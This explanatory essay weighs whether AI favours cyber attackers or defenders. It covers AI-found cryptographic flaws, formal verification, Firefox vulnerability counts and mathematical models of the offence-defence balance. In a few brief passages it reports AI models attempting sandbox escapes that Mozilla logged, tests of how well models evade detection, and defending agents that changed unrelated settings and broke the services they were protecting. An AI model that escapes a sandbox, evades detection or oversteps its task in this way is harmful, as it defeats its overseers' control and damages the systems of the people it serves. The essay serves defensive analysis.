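On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, so any program that uses an affected method is exposed, even if engineers wrote it carefully and verified it completely. AI systems had previously found mistakes in how programmers used encryption, as in wolfSSL, but Anthropic reports elsewhere that Claude can now find mathematical flaws in the algorithms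 themselves.

It is hard to say how serious the weaknesses are, because the companies have not named the algorithms or published their methods. They say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) quotes a notice in which the US National Security Agency called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". On the same day, the agency and two other federal bodies said in a joint statement that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Both descriptions could be accurate if an attack is possible but slow or expensive.

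The companies appear to take the problem seriously, as they have brought forward the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. They are moving to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods that use different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect the US standards for these methods. But nobody has proved that the mathematical problems behind these methods are hard either. Confidence in them comes from years of failed attempts to solve them, and AI could make such attempts far more effective.

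Replacing an encryption method means installing new code, which may have flaws of its own, and proofs help here too. Reinhardt reports in *2.5 billion devices now run verified code* that Apple has published proofs for its versions of two post-quantum algorithms, in a library that runs on that many devices. Engineers can also apply the idea behind isolation to encryption by combining methods. Signal's newer handshake, the exchange in which two phones agree on a key, mixes an older method with a post-quantum one, so an eavesdropper has to break both.

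### Human engineering or AI engineering?

People developed memory-safe languages, sandboxes and formal verification long before today's AI systems, and they wrote and verified seL4 without AI. People can produce very strong software on their own, but until recently they could do so only for small programs and at enormous cost. Rust and isolation are affordable without AI, but proofs about large amounts of existing code are not.

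Even with AI, people do an important part of the work. In AlphaProof Code, a person guides the agent that writes the specifications, while other agents write the proofs without help. The 6.5 million lines of proof about Signal depend on about 26,000 unproved lines that state what the code should do and how the processor works. The proof checker can check the proofs, but someone has to read those 26,000 lines and judge whether they are right.

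Proofs are also a partial exception to the claim that defenders need AI at least as strong as the attackers' AI. A proof is equally valid whether a strong model, a weak one or a person wrote it, so defenders with a weaker model could still rule out a class of flaw completely, provided the model was good enough to finish the proof. Model strength still matters in choosing what to prove, because a stronger attacker may think of an attack that the specification doesn't cover, and the proof offers no protection against it.

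Proofs are also still easier to obtain for small programs than large ones. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with widely used codebases of under 200,000 lines, and only with a definite plan for getting people to adopt the result. Curl, at 176,000 lines, is under that limit, but the Linux kernel exceeds it more than a hundredfold. The paper recommends other defences for larger systems and for organisations that need protection sooner.

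## Are there few enough flaws for defenders to find them all?

Proofs are still out of reach for most software, so defenders have to find and fix its flaws one at a time. How much this helps depends partly on how many flaws there are. Suppose a program has 20 flaws and an attacker knows five of them. If the developers find and fix ten at random, the attacker loses 2.5 of them on average. If the program has 10,000 flaws instead, fixing ten leaves the attacker with all five about 99.5% of the time. Security researchers call flaws "sparse" in the first case and "dense" in the second.

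Attackers and defenders both tend to find the easy flaws first, so fixing a few hundred of them may stop most attackers even if thousands of hard ones remain. The overlap between what the two sides find therefore matters more than the total number of flaws.

### The debate before AI

At the Black Hat conference in 2014, the security specialist Dan Geer proposed that the US government buy every vulnerability on the market, at ten times any competing bid, and make them public. The plan makes sense only if flaws are sparse, because if they are dense, the government would spend a fortune and attackers would find others.

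Schneier wrote in The Atlantic the same year that flaws were plentiful and that American and Chinese hackers would mostly find different ones. But he added that some flaws are much easier to find than others. Tools that remove a whole class of flaws could therefore improve security a great deal, even if fixing flaws one at a time did not.

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla looked for evidence that developers were using up a limited supply of flaws. If they were, people should report fewer flaws in any one version of a program as it ages. Rescorla found no clear decline in the operating systems he examined. He concluded that finding and publishing flaws might do more harm than good, because each announcement helps attackers target users who haven't installed the patch, while the fix barely reduces the number of flaws left.

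Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found a more hopeful result in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They took the flaws reported in OpenBSD over seven and a half years, starting in 1998, and traced each one to the version that introduced it. Of these, 62% were already in the code when the period began. Reports of these old flaws became rarer, but slowly. It took at least 2.6 years for people to report half of them.

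The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found also dates from 1998, so it was in the code for nearly all of that period, but nobody counted it. Ozment and Schechter measured a decline in the flaws that people could find with the methods of the time. We can infer little from it about how many flaws were left for a better method to find.

### How often do two people find the same flaw?

The rediscovery rate measures the overlap more directly. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected. In a typical year, someone else found and published only 5.7% of the underlying flaws. The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years before their flaws became public.

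Trey Herr, Schneier and Christopher Morris found much higher rates in *Taking Stock* (2017), using records of more than 4,000 flaws in browsers, Android and OpenSSL. Someone else also found about 14% of the Android flaws within 60 days, and about 20% within 90 days. For Chrome, it was about 13% within 60 days.

The rates differ mainly because the studies looked at different flaws. RAND's came from a group that collects exploits, and such a group wants flaws that will stay secret. The RAND figure also leaves out anyone else who found a flaw and kept quiet. Herr and his co-authors counted duplicate reports about popular products, where many people search the same code with similar tools, often for a reward. The RAND figure is probably the better guide to the subtle flaws a spy agency might hoard, while Herr's higher figure is probably better for flaws that a popular method can find.

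AI probably makes rediscovery more common, since many people now use the same few models to search the same well-known projects. In 2026 two security firms, Calif and Wiz, independently found the same flaws in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web, and attackers then exploited those flaws. This one case doesn't give a rate of rediscovery, because it leaves out the flaws that only one firm found. In OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel, about a third of the flaws were already under public discussion, which gives a rough rate.

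The largest set of figures comes from Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its models have found. VulnCheck compared two versions:

| | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Findings made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |

VulnCheck gets a duplicate rate of about 4.4% by dividing the duplicates by all findings, which is probably the wrong denominator. In VulnCheck's earlier article on the ledger, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), the fixed, withdrawn, duplicate and pending entries add up to exactly the 2,736 public entries. Anthropic therefore seems to give these labels only to findings it has made public, and duplicates were about 23% of public findings in November.

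Even the 23% figure may overstate how often other people find the same flaws. Anthropic may have made some entries public because someone else had already found the flaw, and some duplicates may be two of Anthropic's own reports about one flaw. The company also updates the ledger in large batches, so the jump doesn't mean that 1,668 rediscoveries happened in eight weeks.

VulnCheck's explanation is that findings wait so long to be reported that others find the same flaws in the meantime. There is some direct evidence for this, since by September maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. If defenders often rediscover each other's findings, attackers who use similar models can presumably do the same, which makes each fix more valuable and delays more dangerous.

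### Does each new flaw cost more to find?

In *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (2020), Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk used almost 300 open-source programs to study how the computing power needed to find flaws grows. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same flaws in half the time. But the number of machines needed to find more flaws in the same time grows exponentially with the number of additional flaws.

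A simplified example shows why. Suppose a random input has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering a program's easiest flaw, a 1 in 2,000 chance of triggering the next, a 1 in 4,000 chance of triggering the one after that, and so on. A fuzzer needs roughly 1,000 inputs to find the first flaw, 2,000 to find the second as well, and 4,000 for the third:

```
inputs needed to find k flaws ≈ 1,000 × 2^(k − 1)
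```

Finding ten flaws takes about half a million inputs, and finding twenty takes about half a billion. But anyone who starts from nothing, including an attacker who tests a version without the fixes, will rediscover the easiest flaws almost at once.

The result probably carries over to an AI system that repeatedly searches the same code with the same model and instructions. Each run has some chance of finding each flaw, so after a thousand runs the remaining flaws are mostly those that any one run is very unlikely to find. The AI Security Institute saw similar diminishing returns from extra tokens in its simulated networks, although attacking a network is a different task from finding flaws in code.

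It carries over less well when the model or the workflow changes. A better model changes the odds of finding every flaw, and some that were nearly impossible to find become easy. The Arizona State team's total for the Linux kernel, for example, more than tripled as the team improved its workflow and trained its models. According to WeLiveSecurity, by the end the students were finding flaws faster than they could write them up.

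Published prices don't show how steeply the cost of finding each additional flaw rises. OpenAI's cost per exploitable Linux flaw, for example, is an average over the whole run. A defender deciding whether to continue needs to know the cost of finding the next flaw, which could be much higher.

### Has the count fallen for Firefox?

Firefox is a good test case because its developer, Mozilla, has used AI to search the browser for flaws since February 2026 and publishes a lot about the results. In April, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called the browser's defects "finite" and said that defenders could "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. If Holley is right, the number of new flaws found should eventually fall and stay low, although a finite number of defects can still be very large.

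Willison (2026), in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, a blog post that takes its title from Mozilla's own, copies out the monthly figures from Mozilla's chart up to April. For later months, the security advisories that come with each release give at least a minimum:

| Month | Security bugs fixed in Firefox |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 17 to 31 a month |
| January 2026 | 25 |
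| February 2026 | 61 |
| March 2026 | 76 |
| April 2026 | 423 |
| May to August 2026 | No comparable total |
| September 2026 | At least 76 |
| October 2026 | At least 244 |
| November 2026 | At least 110 |

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 258 in all of 2025. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* breaks down the April total by source. Mythos Preview found the 271 bugs that Mozilla announced with Firefox 150. Outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla found the other 111 itself, about a third with Mythos Preview, a third with other AI models and a third with older methods such as fuzzing. Overall, AI found at least four-fifths of the bugs.

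The gap in the table exists because Mozilla used to group the memory-safety bugs its own staff found into a few bundles, each with one CVE. The three bundles in Firefox 150 contained 316 bugs. Mozilla (2026) lists 40 entries for Firefox 152, released in June, but three of them are bundles that could hold a handful of bugs or hundreds.

By October Mozilla had begun to publish a separate advisory for every bug (Mozilla, *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158*, 2026). The October figure combines the 77 flaws fixed in Firefox 158 (eSecurity Planet, *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes*, 2026) and the 167 fixed in Firefox 159 (OpenNET, *Релиз Firefox 159*, 2026). The September figure of 76 comes from Antipov's *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (2026). The November figure covers only Firefox 161 (OpenNET, *Релиз Firefox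 161*, 2026). Mozilla also released Firefox 160 and two smaller security updates that month, so the true total is higher.

Comparing single releases makes the fall in security fixes look steeper than it was. Firefox 150 fixed more than 271 security bugs and Firefox 158 fixed 77, but Mozilla has released new versions more often since September, now every two weeks, so each release contains fixes from a shorter period.

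The monthly count has probably fallen since April, but October's two main releases still fixed more than 11 times as many flaws as an average month in 2025. April was unusual because Mozilla released all the results of its first evaluation of Mythos Preview at once, so a drop would be normal even if plenty of flaws remained.

The flaws also don't seem to be getting less serious. Mozilla rated 66% of the 271 flaws from April as high severity, and 65% of the 167 in Firefox 159. If defenders were running out of serious flaws, we might expect that share to drop. However, Mozilla bases the rating mostly on the kind of crash and doesn't usually check whether anyone could build an exploit, so the share might stay the same even if the flaws were becoming less dangerous.

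Mozilla wrote in May, "We haven't bottomed on all the latent bugs in Firefox". At the time, its system searched only the files and functions that staff and automated signals had picked out. The monthly bug count therefore also depends on how much of the browser Mozilla searched.

Mozilla seems to have eliminated one kind of flaw in Firefox. Outside researchers had escaped the browser's sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla changed the design so that nobody can alter these templates by default, rather than fixing each report separately. Its logs later recorded many failed attempts by AI models to escape this way. This supports Schneier's point from 2014, since one design change stopped attacks that a long series of patches might have missed.

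### What refills the supply?

Even a complete search covers only the code that exists at the time. In Ozment and Schechter's study of OpenBSD, a project known for careful programming, 38% of the reported flaws entered the code after the study period began. Firefox now gets a new version every two weeks, and each one can introduce new flaws.

AI also writes a growing share of new code. In its 2025 *GenAI Code Security Report*, the security firm Veracode gave more than 100 language models 80 programming tasks that could each be solved securely or insecurely. The models chose an insecure solution 45% of the time, and larger models did little better than small ones. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), a study led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, tested coding agents on 200 tasks from real open-source projects. The best-performing combination of agent and model, SWE-agent with Anthropic's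 Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 61% of the tasks, but only 10.5% of its solutions were both working and secure.

These figures don't show that AI writes worse code than people. Veracode didn't test human programmers on the same tasks, and the Carnegie Mellon team chose tasks on which human programmers had introduced a vulnerability. Both studies also tested models that are now far behind the best, so newer ones may do better.

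The amount of new code could matter more than the number of flaws per line. If AI halves the number of flaws per line but developers write five times as many lines, they will add two and a half times as many flaws. But developers can have an AI auditor check new code before anyone installs it. Mozilla plans to scan each change as programmers submit it. If that works well, most new flaws will never reach users, and the flaws in released software will mainly be old ones and those the auditor can't detect.

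Stronger models also add to the supply of flaws by making existing ones findable. Mozilla's work with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, and its work with Mythos Preview led to 271 in Firefox 150, according to the Mozilla post quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). The model was not the only cause of the increase. Anthropic sent Mozilla the first batch of bugs, and Mozilla then built its own search system on top of its fuzzing infrastructure. That system found many more flaws even with Opus 4.6. But Mozilla says each better model improves every part of the system, from guessing where a flaw is to building a test that proves it.

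Many of the newly found flaws had been in Firefox for years. One was 20 years old, in code that converts documents from one format to another. Fuzzers had missed another for years. It let a table with more than 65,535 rows overflow a 16-bit number, much as the extra slices did in FFmpeg. These cases suggest that the same few kinds of mistake recur across programs, so a model that learns to spot one kind may find it in many places.

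### What would a falling count prove?

Anscombe, in WeLiveSecurity's article on Black Hat, argues that flaw discoveries may be heading for a peak. AI could eventually check all old software, after which new findings would come only from better models. Developers would meanwhile use the same models to remove flaws from new software before release. He admits that this may be "misplaced optimism", and his figures for Microsoft's monthly updates showed no sign of a peak, rising from 169 CVEs in April 2026 to 622 in July. Those totals are hard to interpret, though, because they can include flaws in other companies' software. Only 208 of the 571 in June were in Microsoft's own.

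If a program's flaw count falls, it could be because few flaws are left, but it could also be because the developers searched less, the current model has already found nearly everything it can, or reporting changed. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) warn in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, since companies don't have to request a CVE for a flaw they find themselves.

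If defenders kept searching at the same rate but found fewer new flaws, that would still be good news, because an attacker with a similar model and workflow would also have to spend more to find a new one. This would hold even if thousands of harder flaws remained, though the protection might end when a stronger model came out.

Two independent searches of the same version would give a better estimate of how many flaws are left. Biologists use this method to count fish, by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. For software the formula is:

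```
total flaws ≈ (found by A × found by B) / found by both
```

If two teams find 100 flaws each and 50 are the same, the program has about 200 flaws. If only five are the same, it has about 2,000. This estimate assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Since both teams will find the easy ones first, the overlap is usually too large and the estimate too low. Using the same model would make this error worse, so the teams should use models from different developers.

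Another good test is to search well-audited code with a new model. In November 2026, OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). Mozilla had been searching the browser with AI for about nine months by then and still had not found every flaw. Mythos Preview had found 271, so the lower number may mean that Firefox has fewer flaws left, but OpenAI may also have searched less of the code.

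## When both sides use AI, which side gains more?

AI lets attackers and defenders search far more code for the same money. A simple model from 2001 shows that even if both sides' searches grow by the same factor, the balance between them can change completely, first in the attacker's favour and then in the defender's.

### A lone attacker and a well-funded defender

In 2001 the security engineer Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, imagined two people searching Windows 2000 for flaws. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer. Brian works for the army and has to find each flaw before Paddy does. Paddy has a day job, so he can spend only 1,000 hours a year on testing. Brian has the source code, dozens of researchers and help from allied governments, and can spend 10 million hours a year.

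Anderson supposed that Windows had a million flaws, and that finding any particular one took a billion hours of testing on average. Call the number of flaws N, the average time M and the hours of testing T. In any one hour, the chance of finding a given flaw is 1/M, so the chance of missing it is 1 − 1/M. The chance of missing it for T hours in a row is (1 − 1/M)^T, which is almost exactly e^(−T/M) when M is large. So:

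```
chance of finding a given flaw = 1 − e^(−T/M)
flaws found on average         = N × (1 − e^(−T/M))
```

With 1,000 hours, Paddy finds one flaw a year on average. Brian has a 1% chance of finding any given flaw and finds about 9,950. Anderson's paper gives 10% and 100,000 flaws, which would be roughly right if Brian had 100 million hours, so Anderson probably dropped a zero from Brian's hours. Correcting the error strengthens the argument, because Brian works 10,000 times as many hours as Paddy and still has a 99% chance of missing the flaw Paddy found. Anderson expected Brian to find it within ten years, but the formula puts the chance of that below 10%.

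Anderson concluded that "Attack is simply easier than defense", at least for large and complex software. Even if only 1% of the flaws matter for security, Paddy, his hypothetical attacker, could make up the difference with 100 volunteers, and today he could rent their equivalent from an AI company. Anderson also considered removing many flaws with a single fix, such as a better compiler, or making the critical part of the system very small. Memory-safe languages now do the first for some software, and small verified kernels like seL4 do the second.

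### What happens when both search more?

Suppose AI multiplies both Paddy's and Brian's hours by the same factor. Suppose also that Brian goes first and fixes everything he finds. Paddy can then use only the flaws that Brian missed and he finds himself. If D is the defender's hours and A the attacker's:

```
flaws the attacker can use = N × e^(−D/M) × (1 − e^(−A/M))
```

| Both sides' hours multiplied by | Share of flaws Brian fixes | Flaws Paddy can use |
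|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 63% | 37 |
| 1,000 | 99.995% | 0.05 |

At first more searching helps Paddy, because he finds more flaws and Brian has still missed most of them. Paddy does best when the hours have grown a hundredfold. After that, Brian removes flaws faster than Paddy's extra hours can make up for, but the hours have to grow about 650-fold before Paddy is back to the single flaw he started with. By the last row, Paddy has only about a 1 in 20 chance of finding anything.

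Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, found the same pattern and called it offensive-then-defensive scaling. Their model is simpler because each side's discoveries rise in proportion to its effort until no flaws are left. If a program has ten flaws and each side has found two at random, the attacker knows of 1.6 on average that the defender doesn't. If each has found five, the average is 2.5, and if each has found all ten, it is zero. They see something similar in land war. A wall along half a border does little good because invaders can go round it, so doubling its length can more than double its value. France's Maginot Line stopped short of the Belgian border in 1940, and the German plan took advantage of this.

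When both sides find the same share of the flaws, the attacker can never have more than a quarter of them to itself. If each side finds a share p, the attacker alone has p × (1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. For Anderson's million flaws, the peak would be 250,000, compared with 37 when Brian works 10,000 times as many hours as the attacker. A defender who works far more hours therefore lowers the peak greatly, though the attacker still gains at first.

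Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed that what one side finds is independent of what the other finds, but they point out that automated tools may find the same flaws as each other more often than people do, which would favour the defender. In the extreme case, where everyone finds flaws in the same order, Brian would find Paddy's flaw in the first hours of his search. The rediscoveries in Anthropic's public ledger suggest that AI produces some overlap. An attacker could reduce it by using a different model from the defender's.

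Nobody knows where real software is on this curve, because nobody knows how many flaws it has. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, thinks both sides have so far covered only a little of the available code and that AI is now moving them towards most of it. He expects a "bumpy transition in 2026 and 2027", because patches reach users slowly, but thinks finding zero-days will eventually favour defence. The flaws OpenAI recently found in Firefox suggest that even very active defenders haven't reached the far end of the curve.

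### Harder flaws, new flaws and missing patches

In Anderson's model, every flaw is equally hard to find. Suppose instead that one flaw in ten is a hundred times harder to find than the rest. This makes little difference over the first hundredfold increase in search hours. But after a thousandfold increase, Paddy, the attacker, can use about one flaw on average, compared with 0.05 in the original model, and nearly all of his chances come from the hard flaws. If the hours then grow another tenfold, he can use 3.7. The attacker's advantage therefore rises and falls twice, with a smaller peak the second time. In practice there are many levels of difficulty, so defenders might see the danger fall for a while and then rise again as stronger AI models start finding harder flaws.

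The model also assumes that nobody adds flaws. Suppose instead that Windows gets 10,000 new ones a year, and that Paddy and Brian both search it continuously after release. Brian searches 10,000 times as much as Paddy, so Paddy is the first to find about one new flaw in every 10,000, or one a year. That number stays the same if both search more, as long as the ratio between them doesn't change. But more searching shortens the average time before Brian also finds Paddy's flaw, from 100 years at the original level of effort to about five weeks if both search a thousand times as much. An attacker can still do serious damage with a flaw that lasts five weeks, but it is much less useful to a spy agency that wants to keep it for years.

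Brian would do much better to search the new code before release. At the thousandfold level, a year's worth of searching would leave less than one of the 10,000 new flaws on average, and Paddy would almost certainly never find it. Many copies of an AI auditor could do that search in far less than a year. This is a strong argument for checking code before release, because if the defender waits until after release, the attacker can start searching at the same time. Garfinkel and Dafoe's optimism about the long run similarly depends on defenders being able to find a large majority of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones arrive.

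The most doubtful assumption is that fixing a flaw removes it everywhere. Some sites stayed vulnerable to Heartbleed for weeks after the patch came out. Brian's work does nothing to protect a machine that never gets patched, and Paddy can use every flaw he finds. The number of flaws he can use grows from one to ten, a hundred and a thousand, and never falls. Paddy may not even need to search, since Brian's patches show him where the flaws were, so more defensive searching can make an unpatched machine less safe.

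Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that many companies are in roughly this position. These "trailing-edge organizations", as they call them, depend on old software, have few security staff and install patches slowly. They cite UK government figures from 2025, in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication and 19% had trained any staff in security in the past year. The first figure is an imperfect measure, since a small firm without a policy may have computers that update themselves. The 40% figure is stronger evidence of weak security, because two-factor authentication is cheap and well known.

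Murphy and Stone think this neglect used to be a fairly reasonable bet, because vulnerable companies far outnumbered skilled attackers. They object that scaling arguments assume defenders will invest more as the threat grows. A company that invests nothing stays at the left of the curve while its attackers move along it. Such companies get some protection from the large technology firms whose products they use, but many also run software of their own that no large firm will check.

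### Does the attacker need only one success?

Lohn's 2025 review lists nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. The first list includes the common security saying that an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. The second includes the claim that attackers must get through all of a target's defences. Both can be true, because one flaw may be enough to get past one barrier, but a company usually has several, such as passwords, firewalls, restricted permissions and software that looks for unusual activity.

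Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, worked out how much the extra barriers help. Today, if a barrier stops one copy of a computer worm, it usually stops a million copies, because they all do the same thing. AI agents could make every attempt different. Suppose there are n barriers, each of which fails with probability p, and an attack succeeds only if all of them fail. The chance that at least one of a attacks succeeds is:

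```
1 − (1 − p^n)^a
```

With ten barriers and five attacks, each barrier can fail 43% of the time and the overall risk is still 1 in 1,000. Each additional barrier of the same quality lets the defender withstand about 2.3 times as many attacks at the same risk. Lohn concludes that small increases in the number or quality of defences can offset exponential increases in the number of attacks.

To make up for a million times as many attacks, the defender would need about 16 more barriers, for a total of 26, which is hard to call "small". Lohn admits that extra barriers can slow down work and annoy users. Improving the existing ten might be more practical, since reducing their failure rate from 43% to about 11% would also be enough.

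The formula also assumes that the barriers fail independently. If several of them run on the same operating system, one kernel flaw may get an attacker past them all. Some systems also have few barriers. Lohn's example is a web service that outsiders can reach directly, where an attacker exploiting a flaw like Heartbleed may face little more than a filter. For those systems, the common saying is much closer to the truth.

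Attackers can also learn, so a second version of the model assumes that an attacker who has beaten a barrier once can beat it every time. With ten barriers that each fail 43% of the time, an attacker who doesn't learn needs about 5,000 attempts on average to get through them all, while one who learns gets through after about 13 failures. Against an attacker who learns, extra barriers help mainly because each failure gives the defender another chance to notice the attacker, throw them out and repair the barriers they broke.

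In Lohn's example, 100,000 such attackers face 15 barriers. Each barrier takes an average of 20 attempts to beat, and the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each attempt. The chance that any of them gets through all 15 barriers unnoticed is less than 5%. But if the defender's chance of noticing each attempt is halved to 2.5%, the same formula predicts about 70 break-ins. A defence that looks safe can therefore fail if AI makes attackers slightly better at hiding. The limited evidence so far is reassuring, since GPT-6 Astra did little better than its predecessor in Irregular's evasion tests.

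### What do defenders have that attackers lack?

Companies that sell software have its source code, while attackers often have only the compiled program. This gives defenders an advantage, except with open-source software, where attackers can read the source too. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, published on Schneier on Security, lists AI's ability to find flaws without source code as the first of several unknowns that will decide the race, and predicts that AI will soon be good enough at it. GPT-6 Astra's success at working out what compiled programs do suggests that the defenders' advantage is shrinking.

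Defenders can also get new models first. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studied a group of large US companies that Anthropic gave early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, comparing them mainly with Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The companies with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to the Chinese companies, and took no longer than before to fix the flaws that people reported to them. The share of their vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. Most of the fall was in zero-days that attackers were already using when they were disclosed.

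Mosk suggests that defenders were finding flaws that attackers had not yet found. That may be right, but the number of exploited vulnerabilities didn't change. If a company discloses more than twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number as before, the exploited share falls by more than half. So the study is good evidence that the extra disclosures didn't lead to extra attacks in the months it covers, but much weaker evidence that attackers lost anything. We would also expect this result on the left of Anderson's curve, where the two sides mostly find different flaws.

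Mosk acknowledges other limits to the study. Chinese companies work under different disclosure rules. They also had their own AI tools, so the comparison measures the value of a better model rather than of AI in general. Finally, Mosk couldn't see whether users installed the patches.

Independent researchers had no access to the model. After the launch, those who had previously worked only on the Glasswing companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. This shift probably helped the other companies. But if criminals respond to the same incentives, they will also turn to smaller firms as the largest ones improve their defences.

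Defenders also lose their head start once attackers get a similar model, which may take only a few months if attackers use one that anyone can download. A few months may be long enough to search an important program thoroughly, but it is a short time to install the fixes on every machine that runs it.

A government that searches for flaws may use them for defence or attack. Anderson gave the example of the head of a US intelligence agency whose staff discover a new way into Windows. Reporting it would protect 250 million Americans, while keeping quiet would allow operations against 500 million Europeans and Japanese. The agency would also get credit for its own successful operations but might never learn of foreign attacks that used the same flaw. Anderson thought the temptation to keep quiet was even greater for small countries, which have fewer citizens to protect and more foreigners to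 attack. If governments think this way, some of the best-funded searches add nothing to defence.

### Who can afford mistakes?

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) predicts that AI will help attackers more than defenders, largely because attackers can tolerate its errors. If an attack fails on one system, it may work on the next. A defender who relies on an unreliable tool may miss an attack or break something important.

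*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* makes the economic side of this argument by considering a criminal who wants the most profit from many victims and doesn't care which of them pays. Suppose that breaking into a small firm is worth $15,000 and one attempt in 500 succeeds. If each attempt takes a person ten hours at $60 an hour, each success costs $300,000, so the attack loses money. If an AI agent makes each attempt for $20, each success costs $10,000, and the attack is profitable at the same success rate. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* calls the old situation "attacker scarcity", in which a shortage of experts limited how many targets faced serious attack at once.

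This is the most convincing reason to expect attackers to gain in the near future, because it doesn't require AI to be better than a human expert at anything. It does assume that failures do the attacker almost no harm. That is true when attackers search code on their own computers, but an attempt on a live network may set off an alarm and show the defender how the attack works.

Defenders can also tolerate errors while searching for vulnerabilities, as long as an automatic check rejects the wrong guesses. Mistakes matter much more when defenders change the software. AI-written patches can pass every automatic check and still be wrong, and a bad patch may reach millions of customers, whereas an attacker can discard an exploit that fails.

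Bengio and colleagues also note that there are no standard ways to assure the quality of AI security tools. This makes it hard for defenders to adopt them in critical sectors such as hospitals, where reliability is essential, while attackers have no such difficulty. Better standards could reduce this disadvantage. More generally, Bengio and colleagues think that choices about research funding, standards and access to models can change the balance between offence and defence.

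### A contest between attacking and defending agents

Most of these arguments are theoretical. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the balance by having AI agents attack and defend the same systems. They ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for security training. In each match, two teams received identical computers with security flaws. Each team had one agent to defend its own computer and another to attack its opponent's. All the agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes.

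This gave 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defence. The defenders patched at least one flaw 54.3% of the time, while the attackers got into the other team's computer only 28.3% of the time. If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But the defenders' lead disappeared under stricter definitions of success:

| What counts as success | Success rate |
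|---|---|
| Attacker gets in | 28.3% |
| Defender patches a flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender patches a flaw and keeps every service running | 23.9% |
| Defender does both and the attacker never gets in | 15.2% |

Neither of the two stricter defensive rates differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, which interrupted services they were supposed to protect. According to the scores, in ten of the 11 matches that had a winner, the winning team won because it had kept its services running better. This supports the view that defence is harder to automate than it looks, because the defender has to preserve everything that already works.

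Balassone and colleagues describe the strict results as near-parity and say they challenge the claim that AI favours attackers. With so few matches, finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the two sides are equal. Under the strictest definition, the data are compatible with anything from a 4-percentage-point lead for defenders to a 30-point lead for attackers.

How we define a successful defence also matters more than the statistics. The strictest definition requires a patch even if no attack succeeds. If the defence only has to keep the attacker out, the defenders' computers survived 33 of the 46 attacks, or 72%. But some survived only because the attacker ran out of time or never found the flaw, and we wouldn't want to credit the defence for that.

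The set-up favoured defenders in some ways. They started with full control of their own computers, whereas the attackers had only an address, and 15 minutes is too short for most long attacks. But defenders also had to find and repair unknown flaws in minutes while under attack, which real companies don't normally have to do. People also had to redirect some of the agents. Claude Sonnet 4 is now far behind the best models, so a new contest might give quite different results. It would be most useful to repeat the experiment with longer matches and varied patch installation times, which Balassone and colleagues suggest.

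### Which systems favour which side?

An article from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that the offence-defence balance is only meaningful for specific operations, with specific goals, between specific opponents. Lohn similarly concluded that AI is too varied a subject for a single answer. The models still give a fairly clear idea of what the answer depends on. Defenders do well where they can search code before release, check their findings automatically and get patches installed quickly. If any of these is missing, attackers do well.

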